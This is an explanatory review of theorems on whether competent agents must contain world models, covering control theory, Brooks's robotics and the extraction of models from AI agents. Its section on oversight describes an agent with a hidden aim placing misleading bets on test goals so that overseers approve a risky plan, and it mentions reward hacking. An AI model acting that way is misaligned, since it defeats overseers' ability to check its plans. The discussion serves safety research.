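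This question is *counterfactual* because it concerns what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to show that the theorems can't recover counterfactual knowledge in general. The doctor's success depends on how often patients recover after the treatment they actually receive, and both explanations give the same recovery rates. A doctor who believed either one could follow the same policy and have no regret.

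In an environment without chance, where each action has only one possible result in each state, the transition function also determines what an untaken action would have led to. In other environments, the theorems show at most that the agent knows what an action will lead to, the same level of causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt established in 2024. An agent may know more, but low regret on these goals doesn't show that it does.

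### Modules and moods

Nayebi draws three further conclusions about the internal organisation of capable agents, and each goes beyond what its proof establishes.

One result concerns modularity. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, some about doors and others about batteries. Low regret then requires the agent's memory to preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but an agent with no modules would satisfy it by keeping a complete record of its history in a single store. The requirement is also weak for rare blocks. With a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, it places no limit on merging histories in a block that makes up 6% of the tests or less.

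A *regime* is a hidden condition that changes which bets are right. For example, an animal that hears a rustle in the grass should bet on danger in a season when predators are about, and on the wind at other times. If the rustle sounds the same in both seasons, the animal can achieve low regret only if its memory distinguishes them. Nayebi likens variables that track regimes to "functional primitives of emotion", which also influence many decisions at once.

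The proof is the theorem about memory with labels added to the histories. It assumes that histories that require opposite bets come from different regimes, so an agent that separates the histories also separates the regimes. A heating controller that stores whether it is summer or winter could meet this standard. The theorem doesn't show that one variable influences attention, learning and action across many tasks, which would make the comparison with emotion more interesting. Nayebi says explicitly that the claim is about organisation, not feelings, and makes no claim about consciousness. But the paper's discussion describes modular specialisation and emotion-like tracking as "inevitable structural consequences of task competence", which is a much stronger claim than the theorems support.

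Nayebi also proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither stores any distinction the tests don't require, then their memories must match up to a relabelling of their states. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because low regret makes each memory at least as detailed as the tests require, and the second condition rules out any further detail. Nayebi suggests that the result may help explain why separately trained neural networks, and even networks and brains, often develop similar representations. That explanation works only if real networks and brains discard nearly everything their tasks don't require, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they do.

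### Competence at some actions only

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) relax the assumptions differently in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They consider only *affordances*, which are pairs of a state and an action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the robot is across the room, where the same movement would grasp nothing.

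Their agent is deterministic, but it may exceed its regret limit on some tasks, as long as the probability of this is less than one half. Regret here is the difference between two probabilities of success, not a ratio. An observer can then estimate the transition probabilities for the affordances. Suppose the regret limit is 0.1, the agent exceeds it on at most 5% of tasks, and the tasks are 100 steps deep. The chance that an estimate is wrong by more than 0.11 is then at most about 3%.

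The calculation assumes that failing at one task makes the agent no more likely to fail at another, which is implausible for tasks that concern the same transition. An agent that believes a move succeeds 60% of the time, when the true figure is 72%, will make the wrong choice at nearly every threshold between the two. These mistakes all have the same cause, so testing more thresholds won't average them out.

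Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether partial models are useful for planning. A large language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks and a tight limit on search, a planner that considered only the actions the language model had listed as possible finished the task in an average of five steps. A planner that considered all actions never finished within ten. The averages come from only four runs, and the experiments didn't test whether competent agents contain such models.

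### How much one goal reveals

For an agent with a single fixed goal, Harwood and colleagues found that an optimal policy carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. This figure is the reduction in uncertainty about the environment for an observer who at first treats every possible transition function as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for a given reward.

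The reward can be any function of the state that isn't constant. The policy assigns one action to each state, without randomness or memory, so with *m* actions and *n* states there are *mⁿ* possible policies.

The proof relies on a symmetry. Suppose two policies differ in only one state, where the first chooses *a* and the second chooses *b*. Swapping the effects of *a* and *b* in that state turns any environment into a new one, where the second policy produces the same behaviour as the first did in the original. So if the first policy was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it.

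The swap pairs off the possible environments without changing the volume of any set of them, so the two policies are optimal in equally large sets. Repeating the argument for the other states shows that this is true of all *mⁿ* policies. Ties don't matter, because two policies earn exactly the same reward only in a set of environments with probability zero. The policies therefore divide the space of environments into *mⁿ* equal parts, and learning which part contains the true environment gives

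log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, and each is optimal in an eighth of the possible environments, so the optimal policy carries 3 bits of information. The transition function has three probabilities for each of the six state-action pairs. Each set of three adds up to 1, so 12 numbers specify the whole function. Recording them to the nearest percentage point would take about 74 bits.

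In the calculation by Harwood and colleagues, a policy that takes the same action in every state carries as much information about the environment as any other policy. This applies even to the regulator that leaves the boiler on low all year, which seemed to contain nothing about the weather because its action never varies. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, which rules out every environment in which some other action would have been better in at least one state. An observer who already knows the agent's goal and that the agent is competent can make this inference, but the information needn't correspond to anything the agent itself could use to make predictions.

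The figure also depends on the observer's prior. It holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. Suppose the observer is already 90% sure, separately for each of the three states, that the first action is better. Learning the optimal policy then gives about 0.47 bits per state, or 1.4 bits in total. Under any prior, *n* log₂ *m* is the most information that learning the policy can give on average. In practice, people often have good reason to favour some actions over others. For example, they can expect walking off a cliff to be a bad idea without studying that particular cliff.

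The theorem covers only optimal agents that see the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave three cases for future work: agents that are nearly optimal, agents that have memory and agents that act at random.

### Information for a single action

The bits in that theorem are about how the environment works. An older theorem concerns how much a controller must know about the state of a system at the moment it acts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without regard to the system's state, with *closed-loop* control, in which it observes the state before acting. Like Conant and Ashby, they measure success by how far the controller reduces entropy. They proved in 2000 that, for a single action,

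closed-loop reduction ≤ largest open-loop reduction + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's choice *C*.

Their example is a system with two states, like a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If it doesn't look at the switch first, the entropy stays at 1 bit whatever it does. If it looks, it can make sure the switch ends up down, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A controller that misreads the switch 10% of the time gets only about 0.53 bits of information from looking, and it can remove only that much entropy.

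A controller that could push the switch down from either position would need no information. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions *dissipative*, because they bring different states to the same result.

The bound holds because, after any given observation, the controller is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states, so its action can't remove more entropy than the best fixed action could. Any further reduction must come from the observation itself, which on average reduces the uncertainty by *I*(*X*; *C*). The argument requires the "largest open-loop reduction" to be the largest over every possible distribution of starting states, as Touchette and Lloyd specify in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

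The same argument applies to the house whose boiler has three settings, where the weather has an entropy of 1.5 bits. An optimal regulator keeps the room comfortable every day, so it removes all 1.5 bits. A fixed setting can remove at most 1 bit, whatever the mix of weather. The regulator's choices must therefore carry at least 0.5 bits of information about the weather. The two simplest optimal regulators carry 0.81 and 1.5 bits. In the insulated house, where low heat is always enough, the bound is zero, although the 1970 theorem counted the constant setting as a model of the weather.

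*Proof Explained*, a forum post, treats the bound as a selection theorem. If a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry information about the state. But this information can be as simple as the reading of a thermometer wired to the boiler, which needs no memory or prediction of what the boiler will do. Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, the bound does not measure whether outcomes are good. However, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis to a broad class of other cost functions.

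*The Algorithmic Regulator* measures a regulator's information about the world without using probabilities, by how much shorter a description of the world becomes once the regulator is known. Harwood and colleagues hope to prove a version of their theorem in similar terms.

To control some systems, a controller must keep gathering new information. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow with every step. Touchette and Lloyd consider the case where these differences grow whichever action the controller takes. If they at least double at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop its uncertainty about the system from increasing. A good model of the system can't replace these observations, because any small error in the starting state would soon make the model's predictions useless.

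## Do these theorems refute the claim that intelligence needs no representation?

Richens and colleagues present their theorem on agents with many goals as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued that a robot can act intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. The theorem refutes one reading of this claim for one class of agents, but it leaves open the reading Brooks defended.

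### What Brooks denied

Brooks was reacting against the usual way of programming robots at the time, in which a program turned sensor readings into a description of the scene, used that description to search for a plan, and carried it out. He wrote that researchers had come to assume that a machine needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities", each tracked over time. He built his own robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering around, which connected the sensors to the motors fairly directly. No layer kept a description of the room for the others to use.

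Brooks did not deny that a robot can have internal states, and he allowed partial models that serve a particular behaviour. A 2020 historical review that shares the title of his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that people often criticised him for advocating "absolutely no representation". He rejected this reading.

An agent can sense its surroundings instead of storing a model of them, because sensing gives it current information. Suppose a robot has to cross a room full of chairs. If it relies on a map, it must keep checking the map against its sensors, because the map will be wrong as soon as someone moves a chair. A robot that steers away from whatever its sensors detect needs no map, but it may take a longer route or get stuck in a corner that a map would have shown. This method works best when the robot can sense what it needs to know at the moment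 it has to act, and when its mistakes are easy to undo.

Richens and colleagues grant that Brooks's view has had success, as developers have since trained model-free agents that generalise across many tasks. But evidence is growing that some of these agents learn implicit world models, and perhaps even plan.

### Three claims about representation

"Intelligence needs no representation" can mean several things:

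- **No explicit model:** an intelligent agent need not have a component that describes the world and that it consults to make plans.
- **No information:** an intelligent agent need not contain information about how its world works, in any form.
- **No explanatory role:** the best explanation of intelligent behaviour need not mention representations.

Brooks held that intelligence needs no explicit model. He had no reason to hold that it needs no information, which is false even of simple robots. A designer who decides how close to a wall a robot should turn, for example, builds in information about how quickly it can stop. The claim about explanation belongs more to philosophers such as Tim van Gelder, who thought that equations of motion could explain thinking better than symbols and computation could. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) similarly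 distinguishes claims about what cognitive systems are from claims about how best to explain them.

The theorems bear on these claims as follows:

| Result | What it establishes | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | Some optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state | None, since a constant response qualifies |
| Internal model principle | The feedback loop can generate the disturbance's pattern by itself | No information, for controllers that cancel disturbances exactly |
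| Wentworth's and Nayebi's theorems on memory | The memory separates observations that call for different decisions | No information, for agents with varied tasks |
| Theorems of 2024 and 2025 | An observer can compute a causal model or transition function from the policy | No information, for robust or general agents |
| Theorem of Virgo and colleagues | An observer can describe any good regulator as having beliefs | No explanatory role, but only by showing that such a description is available |

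None of these results shows that an agent needs to consult an explicit model. The 2025 theorem covers every agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, so it can't show that any particular internal design is necessary.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They argue that model-free methods were attractive mainly because they avoided the difficulty of learning a world model, and that a general agent can't avoid that difficulty. This is correct if "learning a world model" means acquiring the information. But model-free training might still be the easiest way to acquire it, and the theorem applies equally to agents trained that way.

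### Springs and rocks

Thobani objects that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle define "model" so loosely that they provide no evidence for internal models. The objection matters because researchers rely on these results. Thobani cites psychologists who took the 1970 good regulator theorem to show that the brain must build and use a model of its environment, by which they meant one that lets people imagine possible futures. A guide for robotics students also cites both results as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

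Thobani gives another example of a constant regulator as an objection to the 1970 theorem. If a golf green slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, then under the theorem a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, counts as a model of where the hole is.

Wonham's abstract version of the internal model principle defines a model more strictly. The controller's states must change by a rule of their own, and different states of the environment must correspond to different states of the controller. A constant state fails this test if the environment changes. Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. Suppose the ground starts at height 0, rises by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then stays at 0.75. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. The spring's length depends only on the height of the ground, and each height gives a different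 length, so the spring's changes mirror the ground's and it passes the test.

But the spring doesn't use this correspondence to predict anything. Its length matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it. If you lifted the bicycle into the air, you couldn't use the spring to find out what the ground ahead is like.

One could exclude the spring by requiring that the environment have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. At the start, a high wave throws the rock up the beach, or a low wave drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions. Now sort its possible states into two groups:

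| Group | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | even times | odd times |
| "Low" | odd times | even times |

The rock is always in the group that matches the current wave, although only the first wave has touched it. It therefore passes even the stricter test, but it is hard to believe that it contains a model of the sea.

Thobani argues that to predict the waves from the rock, a person would need either an endless list of which clock states belong to which group, which nobody could store, or some genuine similarity among the states in each group. Thobani sees no reason to expect such a similarity in general. Here, the states do have one if the clock simply counts, because a person could then check whether the count is odd or even. But Thobani also argues that the rock has no model because the rock itself does nothing with the correspondence, and that objection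 still applies.

These examples count against the abstract principle more than the original. The bicycle levels out because the ground does, and would do so even with a rigid fork instead of the spring. Francis and Wonham's theorem for linear systems doesn't require a controller to copy disturbances that die away on their own, but a controller that cancels a sine wave must contain an oscillator, which keeps running when the error is zero. If the oscillator stopped, the room's temperature would swing again.

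Thobani also suggests that a real model's variables must make predictions that represent something in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to succeed at a task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who or what uses it. Thobani considers also requiring that the model can run without input from the world, but thinks a limited ability to do this may be enough. The oscillator arguably meets these conditions minimally, since it generates the disturbance's next value and the controller uses that value to set the heater.

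Enactivists, who hold that cognition consists in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, deny that a model has to represent anything. Some of them read the 1970 theorem as showing that the organism's activity, including its actions, is the model. Thobani replies that they then need another way to exclude trivial cases. Their view also fits badly with a common reason for thinking that animals have models, which is that a model lets an animal consider an action without performing it.

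### Information and use

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 meet the first half of Thobani's condition. They show how to recover predictions about the real environment, such as a 72% chance that a move to the left succeeds, with a limit on the error. The procedure of Richens and colleagues is also the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, so an observer doesn't have to tailor the correspondence to each case. An observer can use it to find probabilities they didn't know, whereas sorting the rock's states requires already knowing how the waves behave.

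The theorems don't establish that the agent can use the predictions. Richens and colleagues write that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also make no claim about what the agent knows. The 2024 theorem has the same limit, because it also relies only on the agent's decisions.

An observer can recover the same estimate from an agent that calculates its answers and from one that looks them up in a table. In the row of five positions, suppose the observer asks each agent whether it would bet on at most *k* successes or more than *k* in ten attempts to move left from the middle. One agent stores the 72% chance of success and calculates each answer. The other has a table with eleven entries, one for each *k* from 0 to 10. The entries for 0 to 6 are "more than", and the rest are "at most". Both agents give the same answers, so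 the observer recovers an estimate of 70% from each.

The two agents respond differently when someone edits their internal contents. If the first agent's stored figure is changed from 72% to 40%, it will switch from "more than" to "at most" at 4 instead of 7, and any other plan that depends on this move will change too. Someone would have to rewrite three separate entries in the second agent's table to produce the same switch, and its other plans would stay the same. The table contains information about the move, but no part of it is a prediction that the agent uses for more than one purpose.

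A real agent couldn't store an entry for every goal, because there are far too many. It must calculate its choices from something much smaller, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. This is a plausible argument for an explicit model, but it relies on memory limits that the theorem doesn't mention. It also doesn't show that the agent uses a transition function, because an agent that handles only some of the goals could use a collection of rules of thumb instead.

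Richens and colleagues describe one way to infer the agent's own model from its behaviour. If the agent does nearly as well as possible *by the standards of its own model*, which may be wrong about the environment, the same procedure recovers that model within the same limits on the error. But this version assumes, as they acknowledge, that the agent has a model, so it can't be used against someone who denies that.

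### Choosing before looking

The goals in the 2025 proof are difficult for Brooks's approach, which is to look at the world instead of storing facts about it. The agent's first move commits it to either "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" successes, before it has made any of the ten attempts. It can sense where it is, but not how often it will succeed, so whatever guides the choice must already be in the agent.

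The argument depends heavily on this commitment. Suppose that the agent starts with no information about the environment but may make ten practice attempts before it chooses. It then bets that the real attempts will go the same way as the practice. It only has to remember whether it had more than *k* successes. If the likelier option has probability *u*, the agent chooses it with probability *u* and the other option with probability 1 − *u*, so its chance of winning is *u*² + (1 − *u*)². The best possible chance is *u*, which gives

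regret = 1 − (*u*² + (1 − *u*)²)/*u* = 3 − 2*u* − 1/*u*.

This is never more than about 0.17, whatever the true probability and however many attempts the goal involves. An agent with one bit of memory can therefore do fairly well on all these goals, in every environment, as long as it can practise first. Before it practises, its policy contains no information about the environment for an observer to extract.

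Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent has no chance to practise when a failed attempt might be fatal. An animal deciding whether to cross a frozen lake can't fall through a few times to learn how often the ice breaks. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. But the reasoning still applies, since the animal also has to commit before it sees the result.

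A defender of Brooks can answer that such choices are rare. An animal can test the ice near the shore, and a robot that enters a blocked corridor can turn around. Brooks thought most behaviour is like this. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals or a few fixed ones. Many simple robots, and perhaps many simple animals, are agents of these kinds.

Even an animal that must commit itself in advance may not need to consult a model. A young squirrel that hides nuts before its first winter can't remember what winter is like. If evolution has given it the habit, its behaviour contains information about the seasons, but the squirrel need not expect snow. The squirrel is a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs no information, but not to the claim that it needs no explicit model.

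The claim that intelligence needs no representation is harder to defend for an agent that has to pursue whatever goals people give it. Neither evolution nor a designer can prepare a separate habit for each goal, and some goals will require the agent to commit to an action before it can check its environment. Such an agent needs general information about what its actions do. Brooks could accept this and still deny that the information must be in a central description of the world.

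### The Watt governor

Van Gelder's favourite example of control without representation was the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which gradually closes the steam valve and slows the engine. As the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating how far to move the valve. The governor has no such separate steps. In 1995 van Gelder proposed that cognition might be more like the governor than the computer.

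The governor does not achieve perfect regulation. In the equations that Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg use, the arms settle at an angle *ψ* from the vertical and the engine at a speed *ω*, where

cos *ψ* = *G*/*k* and *n*²*ω*² = *g*/(*l* cos *ψ*).

Here *G* is the load on the engine, *k* is the load it can carry with the valve fully open, *n* is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, *l* is the length of the arms and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Together the equations imply that the settled speed is proportional to 1/√*G*, so with 10% more load the engine runs about 5% slower as long as the extra load remains.

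This puts the governor outside the internal model principle, which assumes that the error falls to zero. The principle doesn't imply that the governor contains a model of the load, so the governor can't be a counterexample. An engineer could remove the error by making the governor control how fast the valve moves instead of how far it is open. The valve would then stop moving only when the engine was exactly at its target speed. If this engine settled, its valve would act as an integrator, and the principle would apply.

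The ordinary governor still contains information about the load. If the load is half of what the engine can carry, the arms settle at 60 degrees from the vertical, and with 10% more load they settle at about 57. Someone who knew *k* could work out the load from the angle of the arms. This is possible only because the regulation is imperfect. With the improved governor, the engine would always return to the same speed and the arms to the same angle, and the information about the load would be in the position of the valve.

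The philosopher William Bechtel argued that the arms represent the engine's speed, since the valve responds to the speed by way of the arms. Van Gelder thought that describing them this way explains nothing that the equations don't. The equations also show that the angle of the arms matches the speed exactly only once the engine has settled. While the load is changing, the arms take time to respond, so the same angle can occur at different speeds.

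By Thobani's standard, the governor has no model, because its arms don't predict anything and will fall if someone disconnects them from the engine. But Thobani doesn't claim that every representation is a model, so the arms could represent the speed without being a model of it. The governor does use its information about the engine. The lookup table has a different shortcoming, since an observer can extract accurate predictions from it but the agent never uses them as predictions.

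Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg show how easy it is to describe the governor as if it did make predictions. They treat it as an agent that observes the angle of its arms, expects the angle to return quickly to a certain value, and acts to reduce the difference between the two. With suitable assumptions about how certain the agent is and how its actions affect the angle, this description leads to the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium:

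d*ω*/d*t* = −(*k*/*I*) sin *ψ*₀ · (*ψ* − *ψ*₀),

where *I* is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed and *ψ*₀ is the settled angle.

They conclude that the model belongs to the observer and that looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake, not that the governor makes predictions. The description includes random noise that represents the agent's uncertainty, but nobody could find this uncertainty in the governor itself. One could also equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

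Virgo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about regulators in general, even a doorstop. If almost any regulator can be described in terms of beliefs, the existence of such a description doesn't settle whether it explains anything. A better test is whether the description helps people predict what the system will do, or what will happen when they change it. The governor's ordinary equations already let people make these predictions.

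### Looking inside a network

The table and the agent that calculates make the same choices, so only evidence from inside an agent can show whether it has an explicit model. Li and colleagues propose testable criteria for neural networks. In one example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using images from a camera. The world is a real living room, and the proposed model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if some simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's position. The function is typically linear, meaning that it multiplies each activity value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If there were no limit on the function's complexity, it could compute the position itself, and finding such a function would show little about the network.

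Three further conditions exclude less interesting cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the network's input gives the same result. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the social and geographical world, so finding such a map in a language model doesn't prove that the network constructed it.
- The model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives it. A network trained to report whether a text is positive or negative will obviously contain that information.
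- The model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. A model may determine the whole output or only some aspect of it.

The causal condition comes closest to Thobani's requirement of use. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron showed whether the review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed the neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, positive text. The neuron affects the tone but doesn't determine which character comes next. In Li and colleagues' terms, it is a partial causal model of the reviewer's feelings.

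A model of this kind is not a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, because it leaves out the effects of actions. And the 2025 theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will meet the criteria of Li and colleagues. Richens and colleagues point out that the network activity of a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, since that activity determines the agent's choices. But it might encode the model in a form that no simple function can decode.

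An experimenter could extend the causal test to the effects of actions. In the row of five positions, the experimenter would find network activity that corresponds to the 72% chance of success, then change it to the value that corresponds to 40%. If the agent used this activity as a prediction, its bets should switch at 4 instead of 7, and it should start avoiding routes that rely on the move. If only one kind of bet changed, the activity would be more like a few entries in a table than a prediction.

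Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt consistently when someone alters its internal picture of the world is close to assuming that it has a causal model. This warning applies to arguments that assume consistent adaptation, but it has less force against an experiment in which the agent may fail to adapt. Examining an agent's internals can also reveal a model when the agent plans too badly for its choices to show what it knows.

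Such experiments may not give a simple yes or no answer. Li and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal representation of the board but also relies on unreliable rules of thumb to predict moves. They expect the models in general-purpose systems to be local at best, affecting the output in some situations but not others.

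## What do the theorems support in arguments about goal-directed AI?

One argument for expecting AI systems to become goal-directed has three steps. Training selects for systems that perform well, systems that perform well on many tasks must model the world, and a system with a good enough model will end up planning in pursuit of its own goals. The theorems on general agents support only the second step.

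### From competence to goals

John Wentworth's programme of selection theorems is meant to make this kind of argument exact. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth asks what an agent's "type signature" is, meaning what kind of thing its goals are, what data structure holds its world model, and how these parts connect to each other and to the world. A selection theorem would show which type signatures evolution, training or market competition tends to favour.

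The theorem of Richens and colleagues fits this programme, but it assumes an agent that already performs well, so it doesn't show that training will produce one. It also can't show that a system has goals of its own, because in the theorem an observer gives the agent a goal, watches its first move, and then gives it another goal.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Someone who has only the policy can't derive either the goal or the world model. For example, an agent in a corridor that always presses the button marked R may want to reach the right-hand end and believe that R leads there, or it may want to reach the left-hand end and wrongly believe that R leads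 there.

Even an exact copy of an agent's world model may not show what the agent is trying to do. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* describes two agents that learned to drive a simulated car in a valley. One earned rewards for reaching certain positions and the other for reaching certain speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were almost identical, with about 42 times less squared error between them than between either model and the true dynamics. (They therefore shared most of their errors, which may come from the training or extraction method they had in common.)

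The argument's last step also needs a link from performance to planning. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now known as the agent structure problem. Such an architecture usually involves a search procedure, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Agent structure problem*. A giant look-up table that behaves like an agent seems to be a counterexample, since it performs no search. But the only practical way to build such a table might be to run an agent-like search first, in which case the process that produced the table would have the agent-like structure.

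Nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem. Alex Altair reported in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) that a research project had been too short to find and prove one. In the discussion of *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* (2022), Wentworth expected that a counterexample might only reveal a gap in the problem's description, and wanted a disproof to show that nothing basically like the claim is true. That is reasonable for a research question, but a claim that can be restated to avoid counterexamples is not yet precise enough to be a premise in an argument about risk.

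Whether a system has the structure of an agent or only behaves like one matters for predicting what it will do on untested inputs. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on the tested inputs may not carry over to new ones, whereas agent-like structure does, and concludes that "it is agent structure that is dangerous". The 2025 theorem gives no direct evidence of such structure, since a table of bets can satisfy it.

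The theorems do suggest that a system trained without an explicit model may still have something to plan with. Richens and colleagues suggest that some sets of simple tasks may require enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, for example, researchers extracted a model from an agent with a simulated arm that had trained only on positions. A new policy trained on that model could reach a target speed almost optimally. The original agent contained the necessary information, but the researchers had to supply the new goal and the further training. So someone may be able to build more from a system than its present behaviour suggests, even if the system never plans anything itself.

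### Can overseers read out what an agent believes?

Some proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate model of the world to check an AI's plans before it carries them out. People may be unable to build such a model for an environment that the AI understands better than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the AI. Their bound on the extracted model's error shrinks as the agent becomes competent at longer goals, and they expect long goals to also bring problems such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people measure its success.

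An overseer might want either of two models. One is the true transition function, which shows what a plan would really do. The other is the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong but explains why the agent chose the plan. The original theorem recovers the first. For the second, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent would nearly succeed if its own model, *M*, were correct. For every goal up to depth *n*,

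*P*_M(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − *δ*) · (best possible *P*_M(success)).

The algebra is then the same, with *M* in place of the environment. An agent that believes a move has a 40% chance of success, when the true chance is 72%, makes too many bad bets for the original theorem to apply. Under the new assumption, though, 40% is a correct estimate of the agent's belief.

This requirement is weaker than the one in Leonard Savage's classic theorem, which derives an agent's beliefs and utilities from its preferences. Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of the possible actions, whereas Richens and colleagues need only the action the agent takes, and they allow for imperfect planning. But they assume that the agent has a model, that it uses the same model to choose its actions on all the test goals, and that it pursues the goals it is given.

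The two versions use the same questions and produce the same number, so an overseer who reads off 40% needs other evidence of the agent's competence to tell whether the figure is a fact about the environment or the agent's mistake. That evidence is hardest to get where the overseer knows least, which is also where a model extracted from the agent would be most useful.

An agent with a hidden aim makes this worse. If it wants the overseer to approve a plan that depends on a risky move, it could bet during the tests as if the move were safe. It would lose some of those bets if anyone played them out, but the procedure uses only the agent's first move for each goal. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent performs well on the test goals, but that assumption is in dispute when people are testing a system because they don't trust it.

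### How much would extraction cost?

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* gives the number of test goals in the 2025 theorem as the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states:

*n* · |*A*| · |*S*|².

With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, this is 100,000 questions. An observer who halves the possible range with each question needs about a tenth as many, and a computer could get through either number quickly.

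The count grows very fast with the size of the environment. A state with 100 yes-or-no variables is a modest description of an office or a computer network, but it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. With the same depth and number of actions, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁶² goals. A computer that had asked a trillion questions a second since the Big Bang would have asked fewer than 10³⁰, so halving the range each time makes no practical difference.

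Most environments have more structure than this calculation assumes. If each variable's next value depends on the action and only three other variables, then 8 probabilities describe it for each action. That makes 4,000 probabilities for 100 variables and 5 actions, which would take about 20,000 questions to estimate. The theorem's goals can refer to sets of states, so an observer could ask about one variable at a time. But the observer would first have to know which three variables affect each one, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find out.

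An overseer checking a single plan could also ask about only the transitions that plan uses. A plan with 50 steps and five foreseeable results at each step involves 250 transitions. This check would catch a plan that relies on an unlikely success, but would miss a side effect that nobody had thought to include in the list of states.

Access to an agent's internals can reduce the number of goals needed to recover its model of the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* uses the reward estimates that a Q-learning agent stores instead of its choices. The value of an action is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action might lead to three states that have values of 10, 4 and 0 for one goal and 0, 5 and 10 for another. If the agent values the action at 6.8 for the first goal and 3 for the second, the probabilities must be 60%,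 20% and 20%. Each goal adds one equation, so an environment where any state can follow any other generally needs as many goals as states, while a deterministic one may need only one goal.

In simulated buildings with four rooms, the researchers recovered almost perfect models with one goal when movement was deterministic, four goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They have not tested the method in very large finite environments. It doesn't cover agents that can't see the full state of their environment or agents that don't learn such values.

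### Attempts on language models

A more basic question for language models is whether their answers and decisions reflect a single belief that an overseer could extract. Three studies from 2026 tested this, and none recovered a transition function.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes everything the model knows about the condition, also knowing the decision shouldn't help anyone predict the condition. It did help, so the models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

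Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead inferred models' beliefs from their behaviour. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, the model gave probabilities, bets and decisions about the same unknown fact. The researchers used some of these answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

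This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer an AI's beliefs from its choices, but every unknown had a yes-or-no answer and every decision took a single step. The beliefs also varied between runs. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. A belief inferred from one run still helped predict the same model's answers in another, but a belief inferred from the same run as the answers generally predicted them better.

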